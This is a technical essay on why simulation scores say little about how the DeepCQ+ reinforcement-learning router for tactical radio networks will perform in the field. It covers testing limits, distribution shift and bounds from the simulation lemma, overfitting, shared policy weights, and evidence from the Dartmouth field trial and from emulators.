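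DeepCQ+ trained only on 12-node networks, so every other size in its tests was an extrapolation. Good results at several sizes support using the router across that range, but they do not guarantee that it will work even at sizes between those tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that engineers cannot assume that software behaves smoothly as conditions change. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, but software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events.

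The hardest test introduces a mechanism that the simulator did not contain. If packet loss in the simulator depends only on distance, no choice of speed, area or traffic will reproduce a reactive jammer, so someone has to write new code to simulate one. A router that copes with this jammer may well cope with similar ones, but the result is little evidence of how it would handle a damaged antenna. If the developers then add the jammer to the training episodes, later tests with the same jammer are equivalent to tests with new seeds.

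Reinforcement learning benchmarks seem to neglect changes to how the environment works. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, but only 19 vary the dynamics, the rules for how the environment responds to an action. The survey attributes this to effort, since rearranging the objects in a simulator is usually easier than building one with adjustable rules.

Any statistical method for predicting performance in new conditions must assume something about how they relate to the old ones. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for a policy's performance on a new task, regardless of how the policy was trained. The guarantee accounts for the limited number of test tasks and of runs on each. But it requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the test tasks, so it does not cover a network facing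 a jammer that was missing from the simulator.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers of safety-critical software ran into the limits of testing long before neural routers existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

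Developers who try to shorten testing by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement may still need an impractical amount of time. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier software experiment and calculated that, for one program, finding the last of the 23 bugs that had to be removed would alone take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a ten-hour patrol without failing, but only a 50 per cent chance of getting through another 1,000 hours. These figures apply only to the environment in which the program ran.

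A tactical router probably does not need to meet the standards of an aircraft control system. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because they must also protect their users from the enemy. If the requirement is one failed run in 1,000, then 3,000 runs without a failure are enough, and a simulator can provide them quickly.

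In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test software can be trusted, including the part that decides whether a result is correct. For a router, most of that software is the simulator.

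### What other evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and this evidence can reduce the number of tests they need. Zhao and colleagues calculated the size of that reduction for self-driving cars. Their method starts with the few beliefs engineers can justify before road testing and makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The zero-failure calculation requires self-driving cars to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. Zhao and colleagues' calculation requires only 69 million miles if engineers are already 90 per cent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they are 10 per cent confident.

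The same method applies to a router that is allowed to fail in at most one run in 10,000. An engineer who is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the true rate is 100 times lower needs about 7,500 clean runs instead of 30,000. One who is only 10 per cent confident needs about 52,000. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if the engineer has good grounds for that confidence.

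Knowledge of the design is one possible source of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of how critical components work inside. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety components without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods.

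Some of this carries over to the hand-written parts of DeepCQ+, but training set the neural network's weights, so a reviewer has no designer's reasoning to check for them. A hand-written cap on the number of broadcasts would be easier to verify, and it would hold whatever the neural network did.

A development method's past successes are limited evidence that its next system will succeed. If the method has produced five successful systems out of five, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the sixth an 86 per cent chance of success. Even that assumes the sixth system is similar to the others, and they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Similarity is even harder to judge for neural policies because retraining can alter every weight, whereas a reviewer can see which lines programmers changed in a hand-written router.

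Evidence from one place can also lose much of its value in another. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that completes its 69 million miles in one city and then moves to a second. If the engineers are certain that the second city is no more dangerous for it, they need no further tests. If they are 99 per cent sure, they need another 19 million miles, and if they are 80 per cent sure, they need 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the engineers' strong prior confidence applied only to the first city.

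Moving a router from the simulator to the field is a similar step, and probably a larger one. Simulators leave out so much that few engineers could justify being even 80 per cent sure that the field is no harder.

Staged use avoids this difficulty by collecting evidence in the field. A unit could try the router in exercises, then use it for routine traffic while an older protocol carries urgent messages. Results from different exercises can be added together as long as nobody changes the policy's weights. But the evidence builds up slowly, because all the radios in an exercise share one network, so a day with 30 radios is closer to one run than to 30. Even after thirty exercises without a failure, the failure rate could still be 9.5 per cent, and that figure applies only to conditions like those in the exercises. It would not cover an enemy who had studied the router and knew when to jam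 it, unless the organisers had someone play that part.

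## Distribution shift when decisions affect later conditions

The third premise of the argument against relying on test scores is that performance can fall when conditions differ from those tested, and that the score does not show how large the drop could be. One theoretical reason is that a router's decisions change the queues and routes it faces next, so a small difference between the simulator and the field can grow during a run.

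### Which part of the problem changes

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) breaks reinforcement learning into the parts that generate each step. An episode begins in a starting state. At each step, the node receives an observation of the state and takes an action, and the environment produces the next state and a reward. A distribution shift occurs if any of these parts works differently in deployment than in training.

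| Shift | What differs | Routing example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Where an episode begins | Training spreads the nodes out, but a real unit switches on its radios while parked together |
| Transitions | What follows from the same state and action | Buildings absorb the signal, so a neighbour 200 metres away receives fewer packets |
| Observations | What a node detects in the same state | Interference near the sender drowns out ACKs for packets that arrived |
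| Rewards | What the same outcome is worth | A message is so urgent that extra copies are worth their cost |

Wibowo and colleagues add a fifth kind, a change in how the hardware carries out the policy. This could happen if an engineer rounds the weights to fit a smaller processor.

A frozen policy does not use rewards in the field, so a reward shift does not change its behaviour, which may no longer suit the users. DeepCQ+, for example, will keep limiting the number of packet copies it sends during a rescue, even when the team would rather have more packets delivered.

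The label for a shift depends partly on what the designer counts as the state. If the state includes a jammer's position, lost ACKs mean that the network has entered a state it never reached in training, while the way observations arise has not changed. Under either label, the policy was not trained on the situation.

In this scheme, a shift is a change in the rules that govern the environment. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one square at every step. The obstacles' positions keep changing, but there is no shift until they start moving two squares at a time or at random.

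A shift can also begin partway through a run. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a model in which the context must stay fixed within an episode. Tests that follow this model might include some episodes with a jammer and some without, but none in which the jammer switches on after ten minutes.

Robustness to one kind of shift is weak evidence of robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms in a simple grid world and then changed one part of the problem at a time. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which part had changed, and none was best in every case. The DeepCQ+ tests varied the number of nodes, area, speed and traffic, which mostly affect starting states and transitions, so they provide little evidence about a shift in observations.

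### Mistakes that change the next decision

A router's mistakes affect its later decisions, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not change the next one. When B broadcasts a packet unnecessarily, the copies enter its neighbours' queues and occupy the channel. Some later ACKs collide with this traffic and never reach B, so B's confidence falls and B becomes more likely to broadcast again.

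According to Rotman and colleagues, one reason a network controller's data in deployment can differ from its training data is that the policy itself may drive the system into states that training never explored. A good policy in an easy simulator rarely fills the queues, so its training includes few examples of emptying them. In the field, a few weak links might be enough to fill the queues, and the policy then has to act in a state that was rare in training.

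A classifier that mislabels one picture in 1,000 makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 pictures. Suppose a router also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, but its first mistake leaves the network in a state where every later step in the run goes wrong. In a run of 100 steps, it averages 4.9 bad steps, almost 50 times as many.

### How much a small error can cost

The *simulation lemma* bounds such losses by comparing the returns of the same policy in two environments, such as a simulator and the field. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the standard version and a proof.

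The lemma measures the difference between the environments by *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any event. If a simulated link loses 5 per cent of packets and the real one loses 6 per cent, the total variation for one transmission is 0.01. Suppose it is at most d for every state and action, and that rewards are the same in both environments and lie between 0 and 1. Then, with discount factor γ,

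difference in return ≤ γ × d / (1 − γ)²

To see why, let D be the largest difference in return from any state. After one step, the returns can differ for two reasons. The environments may lead to different next states, and since no return exceeds 1 / (1 − γ), moving a share d of the probability changes the expected future return by at most d / (1 − γ). Even from the same next state, the returns may differ by up to D. Both effects lie one step ahead, so γ multiplies them:

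D ≤ γ × [d / (1 − γ) + D]

Solving this for D gives the lemma.

DeepCQ+ was trained with γ = 0.99, for which the highest possible return on this scale is 100. The lemma allows the return to fall by 9.9 if d is 0.001 and by 99 if d is 0.01, so at the larger value it guarantees almost nothing. A change in packet loss from 5 to 6 per cent is enough to make d 0.01.

Lobel and Parr show that the standard formula overstates the worst case. It lets the environments drift apart by a further d at every step, even after more than the whole of the probability has drifted. They instead track the share that the two environments still have in common, which is at least (1 − d)ᵗ after t steps. This gives an exact limit:

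1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − d))

The largest possible loss is then 9.0 for d = 0.001 and 49.7 for d = 0.01, and the second is still about half the maximum return.

Discounting also makes the limit look better than it would for a delivery ratio, which counts late packets as much as early ones. Lobel and Parr derive a version without discounting, in which a d of 0.001 allows a loss of 68 per cent of the maximum over 3,000 steps, the length of a DeepCQ+ episode.

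These are worst cases, not forecasts. Lobel and Parr's example has only two states, which in a radio network could be "working" and "failed". In the simulator, a working network keeps working. In the field, it fails with probability d at each step and never recovers. Real networks usually recover. If a failed network had a 10 per cent chance of recovering at each step, the discounted loss for d = 0.001 would fall from 9.0 to 0.9. How quickly a router recovers from failures can therefore matter as much as how often they occur.

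Errors in the simulator also do no harm in states the router never reaches. For example, a valley can be modeled completely wrong without affecting the router if no vehicle ever drives into it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that weights errors by how often the policy visits each state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly writes the difference in return as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's path in the true environment. But developers who have only the simulator cannot be sure which states the router will reach in the field.

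The lemma's limit on the loss is consistent with the third premise, because the limit depends on d and a test score contains no information about d. To find d, an engineer would have to measure how the real network behaves in all the states that matter. Even if those measurements showed that the simulator was very accurate, the limit would still allow a serious loss.

### When a missing ACK has two causes

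Some shifts are hard to notice because the policy's inputs look normal. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq et al., 2025) describes this for learned traffic lights that observe the queue in each lane. If traffic changes, the controller may face queues that were missing from its training data, and more data can help. But a queue that looks the same as one in training can also develop differently because more cars are on the way, so the best action may be different. Taschin and colleagues tested a method designed to adapt to new traffic, and it still had errors of up to 22 per cent in some conditions.

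For a router, the equivalent is a missing ACK. When router B receives no ACK from its neighbour C, C may have left, or it may be passing the packets on while a jammer near B keeps B from receiving its ACKs. Suppose a delivery to the destination, D, earns 10 points, a single transmission to C deducts 1, and a broadcast, including all the copies it creates, deducts 5. Some other neighbour can always get the packet to D, but B doesn't know which one, so it has to broadcast to reach it.

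| | Send to C alone | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| C has left | −1 | 5 |
| C is in range, but B cannot hear its ACKs | 9 | 5 |

Broadcasting is better unless the chance that C is still there exceeds 60 per cent. If neighbours in the simulator almost always fall silent because they have left, training will correctly produce a policy that broadcasts. Under jamming, the same policy loses 4 points on every packet.

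DeepCQ+ inherits this interpretation of missing ACKs from CQ+. Kaviani and colleagues attribute the drop in confidence after a missed ACK to a path failure. The reward also depends on ACKs, so further training under jamming might not help. Normally, a broadcast incurs a larger penalty than a unicast because it creates extra copies. If B receives no ACKs, it counts no copies and both actions incur the same penalty for getting no response, so training would no longer discourage unnecessary broadcasts.

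A router that works well in both situations has to tell them apart. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. If two environments bring an agent to the same observed state but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents at that point in each.

The theorem also gives a minimum for this difference. In the example, the right action is better by at least 4 points in each situation. Suppose B always reaches this decision at step 10, γ is 0.99, and B's return is within 0.4 points of the best possible in each situation. Then the distributions of B's memory contents in the two situations must differ by at least 0.78 in total variation, where 1 means that they don't overlap.

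DeepCQ+ has some memory, since its tables summarise past ACKs. If C has left, B should still receive ACKs from E when it sends E a packet, whereas a jammer next to B may stop ACKs from all the neighbours. The policy receives confidence values for several neighbours, so this difference could show up in its inputs. But training without jamming does not reward the policy for using the difference, and a jammer that blocked only C's ACKs would not produce it. A measurement of radio noise would be more direct, but DeepCQ+ does not have one as an input.

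Two changes can hide each other. Suppose that 10 per cent of ACKs go missing in training, all because neighbours have moved away. In the field, the neighbours stay close, but a jammer blocks 10 per cent of the ACKs. The overall loss rate is the same, but the best response is different. Wibowo and colleagues make the same point with a robot that usually starts on the left in training and on the right in deployment, where its camera also shows a mirror image. Its first observations look the same as in training, and the change may only show once it moves.

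### Learning the training environments too well

A policy can do badly in new environments even when the rules stay the same, because it has overfitted, or learned details of its training environments that do not apply elsewhere. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small mazes. The agents trained on between 10 and 10,000 mazes and were tested on new ones from the same generator. The best agents reached the maximum reward in training whatever the number of mazes, but their test rewards varied widely, and those trained on ten mazes did badly.

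In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly chose which objects in each training maze were good, so nothing an agent learned could help it in a new maze. With few training mazes, the agents still got nearly perfect training scores, which means they had memorised the mazes. Researchers often add random starting positions or randomly repeated actions to prevent or expose such memorisation, but neither technique did so reliably.

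Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels:

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 |

Choosing agents by their training score would have selected the ones that did worst on new levels. A larger neural network did better, scoring 97.8 on new levels after training on 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the comparison to more games and found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on training levels.

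DeepCQ+ probably did not memorise its 15,000 training episodes in this way, because its neural network is small and it also did well in larger radio networks. But the episodes all use the same simulated radio, so for learning how radio links behave, they are closer to one training level than to 15,000.

Limited training causes a second problem, which Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. Many possible environments are consistent with what happened in training, and a deployed policy cannot observe which of them it is in. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an *epistemic POMDP*, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden because the agent lacks knowledge. One of the possible environments is drawn at random at the start, and the policy is not told which. If the assumed probabilities of the environments are right, a policy's average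 score in this decision problem equals its expected score in deployment.

One experiment demonstrated the problem with an agent that had to keep guessing what an image showed until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. In training, the agent learned the right answer for every image, so it never had to learn what to do after a mistake. When it misjudged a new image, it kept repeating the same wrong guess. A version that tried its next most likely answer after each mistake did better on new images, although both did equally well in training.

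The difference can be large. Suppose there are two possible answers, each wrong guess loses one point, and the agent's first guess is right 80 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.99, an agent that repeats a wrong guess for ever loses 100 points, so its average loss is 20. An agent that switches after one mistake loses an average of 0.2.

CQ+'s hand-written tables partly protect DeepCQ+ against this, because they eventually lead B to switch to another neighbour. Until B switches, how much it broadcasts depends on what a neighbour's silence indicated during training.

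Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in most of the possible environments and still do very badly on average. The best policy under uncertainty may even choose actions that are not optimal in any of them. B's broadcast is such an action. Broadcasting makes sense only because B lacks information about which neighbours can reach D. With that information, B would send a single copy to one of them, whether or not C had left.

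One remedy is to prepare the policy for several possible environments. Ghosh and colleagues trained four linked policies on different samples of game levels and combined them. On new levels, the combination beat PPO, the algorithm behind DeepCQ+, in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below the untrained policy's score, while the combination avoided this decline.

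In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025), a policy optimised for one possible environment did very well there but generally poorly in the others. Using worst-case evaluation to choose the training environments produced more robust policies. On a problem with more than 100,000 possible environments, choosing the training environments at random gave much worse and less stable results than this method.

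In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on a wide range of simulated conditions to control how data is sent over each radio link in a mobile phone network. With constant heavy traffic, it matched policies specialised for that setting and achieved about 10 per cent more throughput than the best conventional method. They warn that varying the conditions without restriction can produce impossible cases, such as signals that do not weaken with distance, which mislead training. This approach also covers only the kinds of variation that the designers thought to include.

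A policy can also gather information during use, but it gives up some performance to do so. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the epistemic POMDP, notes that this happens at test time even with methods that balance exploration and performance optimally. A router would explore by sending probe transmissions, which add traffic to a channel that may already be full.

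### Many radios with the same weights

Kaviani and colleagues consider the shared policy key to making DeepCQ+ scalable and practical. It also means that the nodes share their weaknesses.

A mobile network relies on having more than one possible relay. Suppose two relays each misjudge a situation 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only once in 10,000 cases. With identical weights and similar inputs, both could be wrong as often as once in 100. DeepCQ+ nodes choose at random between unicast and broadcast, so they do not all broadcast in the same slot. But the same neural network sets each node's probability of broadcasting, so if that probability is too high for one node, it is probably too high for its neighbours.

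These errors can also feed on one another. Suppose each unnecessary broadcast collides with enough ACKs to cause an average of k further unnecessary broadcasts. The total is then

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. With k = 0.5, one mistake leads to two broadcasts in total, and with k = 0.9 it leads to ten. If k reaches 1, the number keeps growing until the channel is full. More nodes within range of one another and heavier traffic would both tend to raise k. There was no sign of such a runaway in DeepCQ+'s tests with up to 30 nodes, but a simulator can only reveal this problem if it models collisions.

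Routers that are not learned can share errors too, since all CQ+ nodes use the same formula. Giving every node a different policy would make the errors less alike but create another problem, because the other nodes are part of B's environment. If a unit updates the software on half of its radios, the other half will face neighbours that behave differently from those in training, even if the new policy is better. Developers would then have to test mixed networks as well.

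### Bad luck, impossible conditions and attacks

A run of missing ACKs does not prove that the distribution has shifted. If each ACK independently had a 10 per cent chance of going missing, five in a row would go missing once in 100,000 tries, so such a run would be strong evidence of a change. But losses in radio networks are seldom independent. A lorry parked between two radios can block five ACKs in a row, and if the simulator included lorries, the same run could have occurred in training.

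A low delivery ratio can also result from conditions that no policy could overcome. If a ridge cuts D off for the entire run, no router can deliver anything to it. If the terrain allows at most 60 per cent of packets to arrive and the router delivers 55 per cent, the router's decisions account for 5 percentage points of the loss and the terrain for the other 40. Regret, the gap between the router's result and the best achievable one, measures the loss due to the router's decisions, although the best achievable result is often hard to calculate.

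An attack tailored to the policy is also a distribution shift, but one in which the attacker chooses conditions because they cause damage. Suppose a router fails in only one of 100,000 possible combinations of node positions, traffic and interference. If terrain and weather determine the combination, that failure hardly matters. But an enemy who knows the combination and can produce it will do so whenever that is useful. Because all the nodes have the same weights, the enemy may need to capture only one radio to find it.

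## How field conditions differ from simulated ones

The argument's second premise, that field conditions differ from test conditions, is trivially true because no simulator matches the field exactly. The differences matter only if they change how well a router works. Experiments with hand-written protocols show that they can, sometimes by enough to make the worse of two protocols look like the better one.

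### How simulated nodes move

Most simulators generate movement from a formula. In the popular random waypoint model, a node waits for a set time, picks a random destination and speed, travels there in a straight line and starts again. Camp, Boleng and Davies (2002), in *A survey of mobility models for ad hoc network research*, point out that nodes tend to gather near the centre of the area, because many trips end there or pass through. This crowding gives packets short routes and a choice of relays, whereas packets sent between vehicles strung out along a valley road have long routes and few alternatives.

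Nodes in random waypoint networks also slow down, on average, during a run. If a node travels 1,000 metres at 20 metres per second and another 1,000 metres at 1 metre per second, the trips take 50 and 1,000 seconds. Its average speed is therefore 1.9 metres per second, although the average of the two chosen speeds is 10.5. Because slow trips last longer, the share of nodes on slow trips grows during the run. If the minimum speed is zero, the average speed keeps falling, and a router may seem to improve only because the nodes are moving more slowly.

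How long nodes pause also affects how often links change. Camp and colleagues report that links seldom changed when nodes paused for more than 20 seconds, even if they moved fast between pauses. They criticise one evaluation that lasted only five minutes, in which nodes moved at 1 metre per second at most and paused for one to five minutes at a time, so its results apply only to networks whose nodes barely move.

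The Gauss-Markov model, which Kaviani and colleagues used for DeepCQ+, gives each node some memory of its earlier movement:

new speed = α × old speed + (1 − α) × mean speed + √(1 − α²) × random number

Direction follows the same rule. When α is 1, a node travels in a straight line at constant speed, and when α is 0, its past speed and direction have no influence on its next movement. Values in between produce movement that looks fairly natural. But each node still moves independently, and the formula does not represent roads, rivers or orders to advance.

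Soldiers and vehicles usually move in groups. The reference point group model sets a path for the centre of each group and gives every member a position relative to it, plus some random movement. Camp and colleagues simulated 50 nodes using Dynamic Source Routing, a protocol that finds routes on demand and writes the whole route into each packet. For the group model, they divided the nodes into 16 groups of two to six. When all traffic ran between groups, a much smaller share of packets arrived than under random waypoint, although those that arrived took about as many hops. Sixteen clusters leave wider gaps than 50 scattered nodes, so the network kept splitting into disconnected parts.

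When half the packets stayed within their group, the protocol delivered more of them and had the lowest overhead of all the cases tested. Testers therefore have to choose the movement model and the traffic pattern together. A platoon whose members mostly talk to one another needs a different test from a platoon that mostly reports to a distant headquarters.

### Six assumptions about radio

Kotz, Newport and colleagues (2004), in *Experimental evaluation of wireless simulation assumptions*, list six assumptions that are common in simulations of these networks:

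- The ground is flat.
- A radio covers a circular area.
- All radios have the same range.
- If A can hear B, B can hear A.
- A node that can hear another at all hears it perfectly.
- Signal strength is a simple function of distance.

They reviewed papers published at two mobile networking conferences between 1995 and 2002. Even in the best years, papers with simplistic radio models clearly outnumbered those with plausible ones. The simulator for *DeepMPR*, the later router from the DeepCQ+ team, dropped the fifth assumption, but reception still depended only on distance.

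To test the assumptions, Kotz and colleagues used data from a trial at Dartmouth College in the United States, described in *Outdoor Experimental Comparison of Four Ad Hoc Routing Algorithms* (Gray, Kotz and colleagues, 2004). Forty people walked around an athletic field of 225 by 365 metres, each with a laptop under one arm and its Wi-Fi card sticking out in front. One quarter of the field was four to six metres lower than the rest. The participants kept walking in straight lines to random points, as in the random waypoint model, but without the pauses. Each laptop recorded its position every second and broadcast a short beacon every three seconds.

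Kotz and colleagues analysed the beacons from the flat western half of the field, where the assumptions were most likely to hold. Reception faded gradually with distance, with no sharp cutoff. At a given distance, it differed by about 10 to 15 per cent depending on which part of the field the sender was in. It also varied with the direction the two people faced, since a body or a laptop could block the signal. Average signal strength followed a simple curve, but the strength of individual packets varied far too much to be predicted from distance.

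The symmetry assumption matters most for a router that learns from ACKs. When one laptop received another's beacon, its own next beacon reached the other laptop only 76 per cent of the time, probably because of collisions. About 44 per cent of all beacons arrived, counting every laptop in that half of the field as a possible receiver. If packets and ACKs behaved like these beacons, 56 of every 100 packets would not arrive, and another 11 would arrive without the sender getting an ACK. About one missing ACK in six would then follow a successful transmission. The share would be higher among close neighbours, where few packets fail to arrive. In a simulator with symmetric links and no collisions, it would be zero, and a policy trained there would learn to treat every missing ACK as a failed transmission.

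### The Dartmouth trial

The trial's main purpose was to compare four hand-written routing algorithms on real, moving computers. Each algorithm ran for 15 minutes. Seven of the 40 laptops sent nothing because of hardware and configuration problems. The other 33 each sent about 423 bytes per second, a light load that matched what Gray and colleagues had seen in trials of a prototype military application.

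One protocol was AODV, which searches for routes on demand. The On-Demand Multicast Routing Protocol (ODMRP) does too, but it puts the data inside the search message and floods both through the network. Any Path Routing without Loops (APRL) keeps routes ready by having every node broadcast its routing table every six seconds.

The fourth algorithm, STARA, resembles Q-routing. It measures the delay on each route and shifts traffic towards the faster ones. It also regularly sends dummy packets along unused routes to avoid the problem that Boyan and Littman ran into, where a node never finds out that a neglected route has improved.

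| | Delivery ratio | Packets transmitted per message sent | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODMRP | 77% | 46 | 1.62 |
| AODV | 50% | 7.5 | 0.37 |
| APRL | 20% | 33 | 0.49 |
| STARA | 8% | 151 | 2.98 |

ODMRP delivered the most because a message had to cross the network only once. With AODV, a request had to get through, then a reply, then the message itself. APRL often had no working route, and lost 63 per cent of messages before they left the sender. STARA congested the network with its own dummy packets. Gray and colleagues implemented only a simple version of STARA and warn against judging the algorithm by it, since a more complex version combines many dummy packets into one. But the result still shows that on a shared channel, exploring to gather information about routes can use up the capacity that the routes need.

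Gray and colleagues then repeated the experiment indoors, with the same laptops and software on two sets of shelves. They imitated the field by having each laptop ignore packets from any laptop that had been out of its range at the same moment outdoors. The ranking reversed, and AODV delivered far more than ODMRP. On the shelves, every transmission physically reached every laptop, so ODMRP's floods of large packets collided. AODV sent fewer and smaller packets, which rarely collided and were no longer hindered by distance or bodies in the way.

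Anyone choosing a protocol from the indoor test would have picked AODV, which delivered 50 per cent outdoors, where another protocol delivered 77. The indoor test used real radios, real software and a recorded pattern of which radios could receive from which others, but it misrepresented the radio channel's behaviour, and that was enough to reverse the ranking.

### How close simulation came

The same researchers also simulated the trial, replaying the recorded movements and running the same routing code, so the main remaining difference was the radio channel. The simulated radio range depended heavily on the formula used for the channel. For the same transmitter and receiver, Kotz and colleagues calculated a range of 604 metres with a formula for empty space, 251 metres with one that adds a reflection from flat ground, and 97 metres with a general formula in which signals weaken faster.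 The field measured 429 metres from corner to corner, so at a range of 604 metres no packet would have needed a relay, and the simulation would hardly have tested routing.

Their best model used the third formula and added random variation in signal strength. It came reasonably close to the measured delivery ratios:

| | Measured outdoors | Best simulation |
|---|---|---|
| ODMRP | 62.6% | 56.9% |
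| AODV | 42.3% | 46.8% |
| APRL | 17.5% | 17.7% |

The measured figures are lower than those of Gray and colleagues for the same trial, possibly because they include messages addressed to the seven dead laptops. If senders chose destinations evenly, about 18 per cent of messages would have gone to those laptops, roughly the size of the difference.

This is a good result for simulation, since the model still assumed flat ground, circular coverage and symmetric links. But Kotz and colleagues had the field data when they set it up, and their settings gave signal ranges that matched what they had observed. A developer predicting performance in a new place doesn't have such data. When Kotz and colleagues removed the random variation and used a fixed range of 251 metres, the simulation greatly overstated AODV's delivery ratio. Someone relying on that simulation could have concluded that AODV was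 never worse than ODMRP.

Even the best model overestimated AODV's performance and underestimated ODMRP's, shrinking ODMRP's lead from 20 percentage points to 10. A simulator's errors are more likely to cancel out in a comparison of DeepCQ+ and CQ+, which share most of their design, than in one of AODV and ODMRP. However, DeepCQ+ and CQ+ differ in how often they broadcast, and the Dartmouth results were most sensitive to the channel when the protocols differed in how much they flooded. DeepCQ+'s advantage in delivery ratio, 1 to 5 per cent, is also small compared with these errors.

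The trial is more than 20 years old and used Wi-Fi cards on a sports field, so its percentages are not reliable estimates for a modern military radio. But slopes, bodies and collisions still affect radio links, and all three are more common on a battlefield than on a sports field.

### Traffic and missing radios

In many simulations, each sender transmits packets of a fixed size at a fixed rate. Camp and colleagues, for example, had 20 senders each transmit one 64-byte packet per second. Karpinski shows in *Wireless Traffic* that common artificial traffic models for wireless local networks drastically distort performance measurements and can reverse the ranking of two protocols. Those networks have fixed access points, so the effect may differ in size in a MANET, but the problem is likely to be similar.

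In the field, the events that increase traffic can also degrade the links. In an ambush, vehicles scatter, everyone reports at once and jamming may begin. Suppose heavy traffic and bad links each occur 10 per cent of the time. If a simulator draws them independently, they coincide 1 per cent of the time. If the same events cause both, they could coincide 10 per cent of the time. A simulator could therefore have the correct frequency for each condition and still produce the worst combination only a tenth as often as it occurs in the field.

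A simulated network also tends to start with every radio present and working. At Dartmouth, seven of the 40 laptops were unusable from the start and another failed partway through, even though there was no enemy and the computers were all the same model. The simulations included these failures because the researchers already knew about them.

### Military scenarios, emulators and digital twins

More realistic tests are available. *Investigation of a GNN approach to mitigate congestion in a realistic MANET scenario* (Maret, Raza and colleagues, 2022) used part of a tactical scenario called Anglova, in which 24 nodes move together from north to south through hilly, forested country. The scenario ran in the open-source emulator EMANE, where the probability of good reception on each link depends on the radio, the packet size and the path between the two nodes.

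Maret and colleagues ran the first 300 seconds with and without fading, the fluctuation in signal strength that a moving radio experiences. The share of messages that arrived and were acknowledged fell from 81 per cent without fading to 54 per cent with it. The figures were similar for a learned router and for a reference method with complete information about the network, so neither could prevent the drop of 27 percentage points caused by this one emulator setting. A developer who reported only the result without fading would be describing a much easier environment.

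Engineers can make an emulator more accurate by measuring the radio in a laboratory. They feed the radio weaker and weaker signals and record the share of packets it receives at each level. The resulting curve shows how the radio responds to a given signal strength, but not how strong the signal will be behind a particular wood in summer, when the leaves are wet. Engineers have also matched the EMANE emulator to real tactical radios, but this provides good evidence only about those radios in the conditions of the measurements.

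A *digital twin* is a simulation of one particular network that engineers keep updating with data from the real one. The Dartmouth simulation was a simple forerunner that reproduced one network's movements and failures on one afternoon. A twin of a mobile phone network can stay reasonably current because the masts are fixed and there is plenty of capacity for reporting measurements. A tactical network would have to send its measurements over the links that carry its messages, and those measurements would be scarcest when links were failing. A twin built from exercise data avoids this problem, but it represents conditions in the exercise, which may differ from those in deployment.

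### An enemy who responds

Unlike terrain and weather, an enemy reacts to the router. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (Aissou, Chou and Kim, 2026) simulated a jammer that uses reinforcement learning to attack a single link whose two ends switch to another frequency when they detect jamming. The jammer has no access to the detector, so it listens for ACKs and for signs that the sender has changed frequency, and learns to do as much damage as it can without being noticed. It was 33 per cent more effective than an earlier learned jammer and 67 per cent better at staying hidden. The simulation did not include routing, but a jammer could adapt to a router's behaviour in a similar way.

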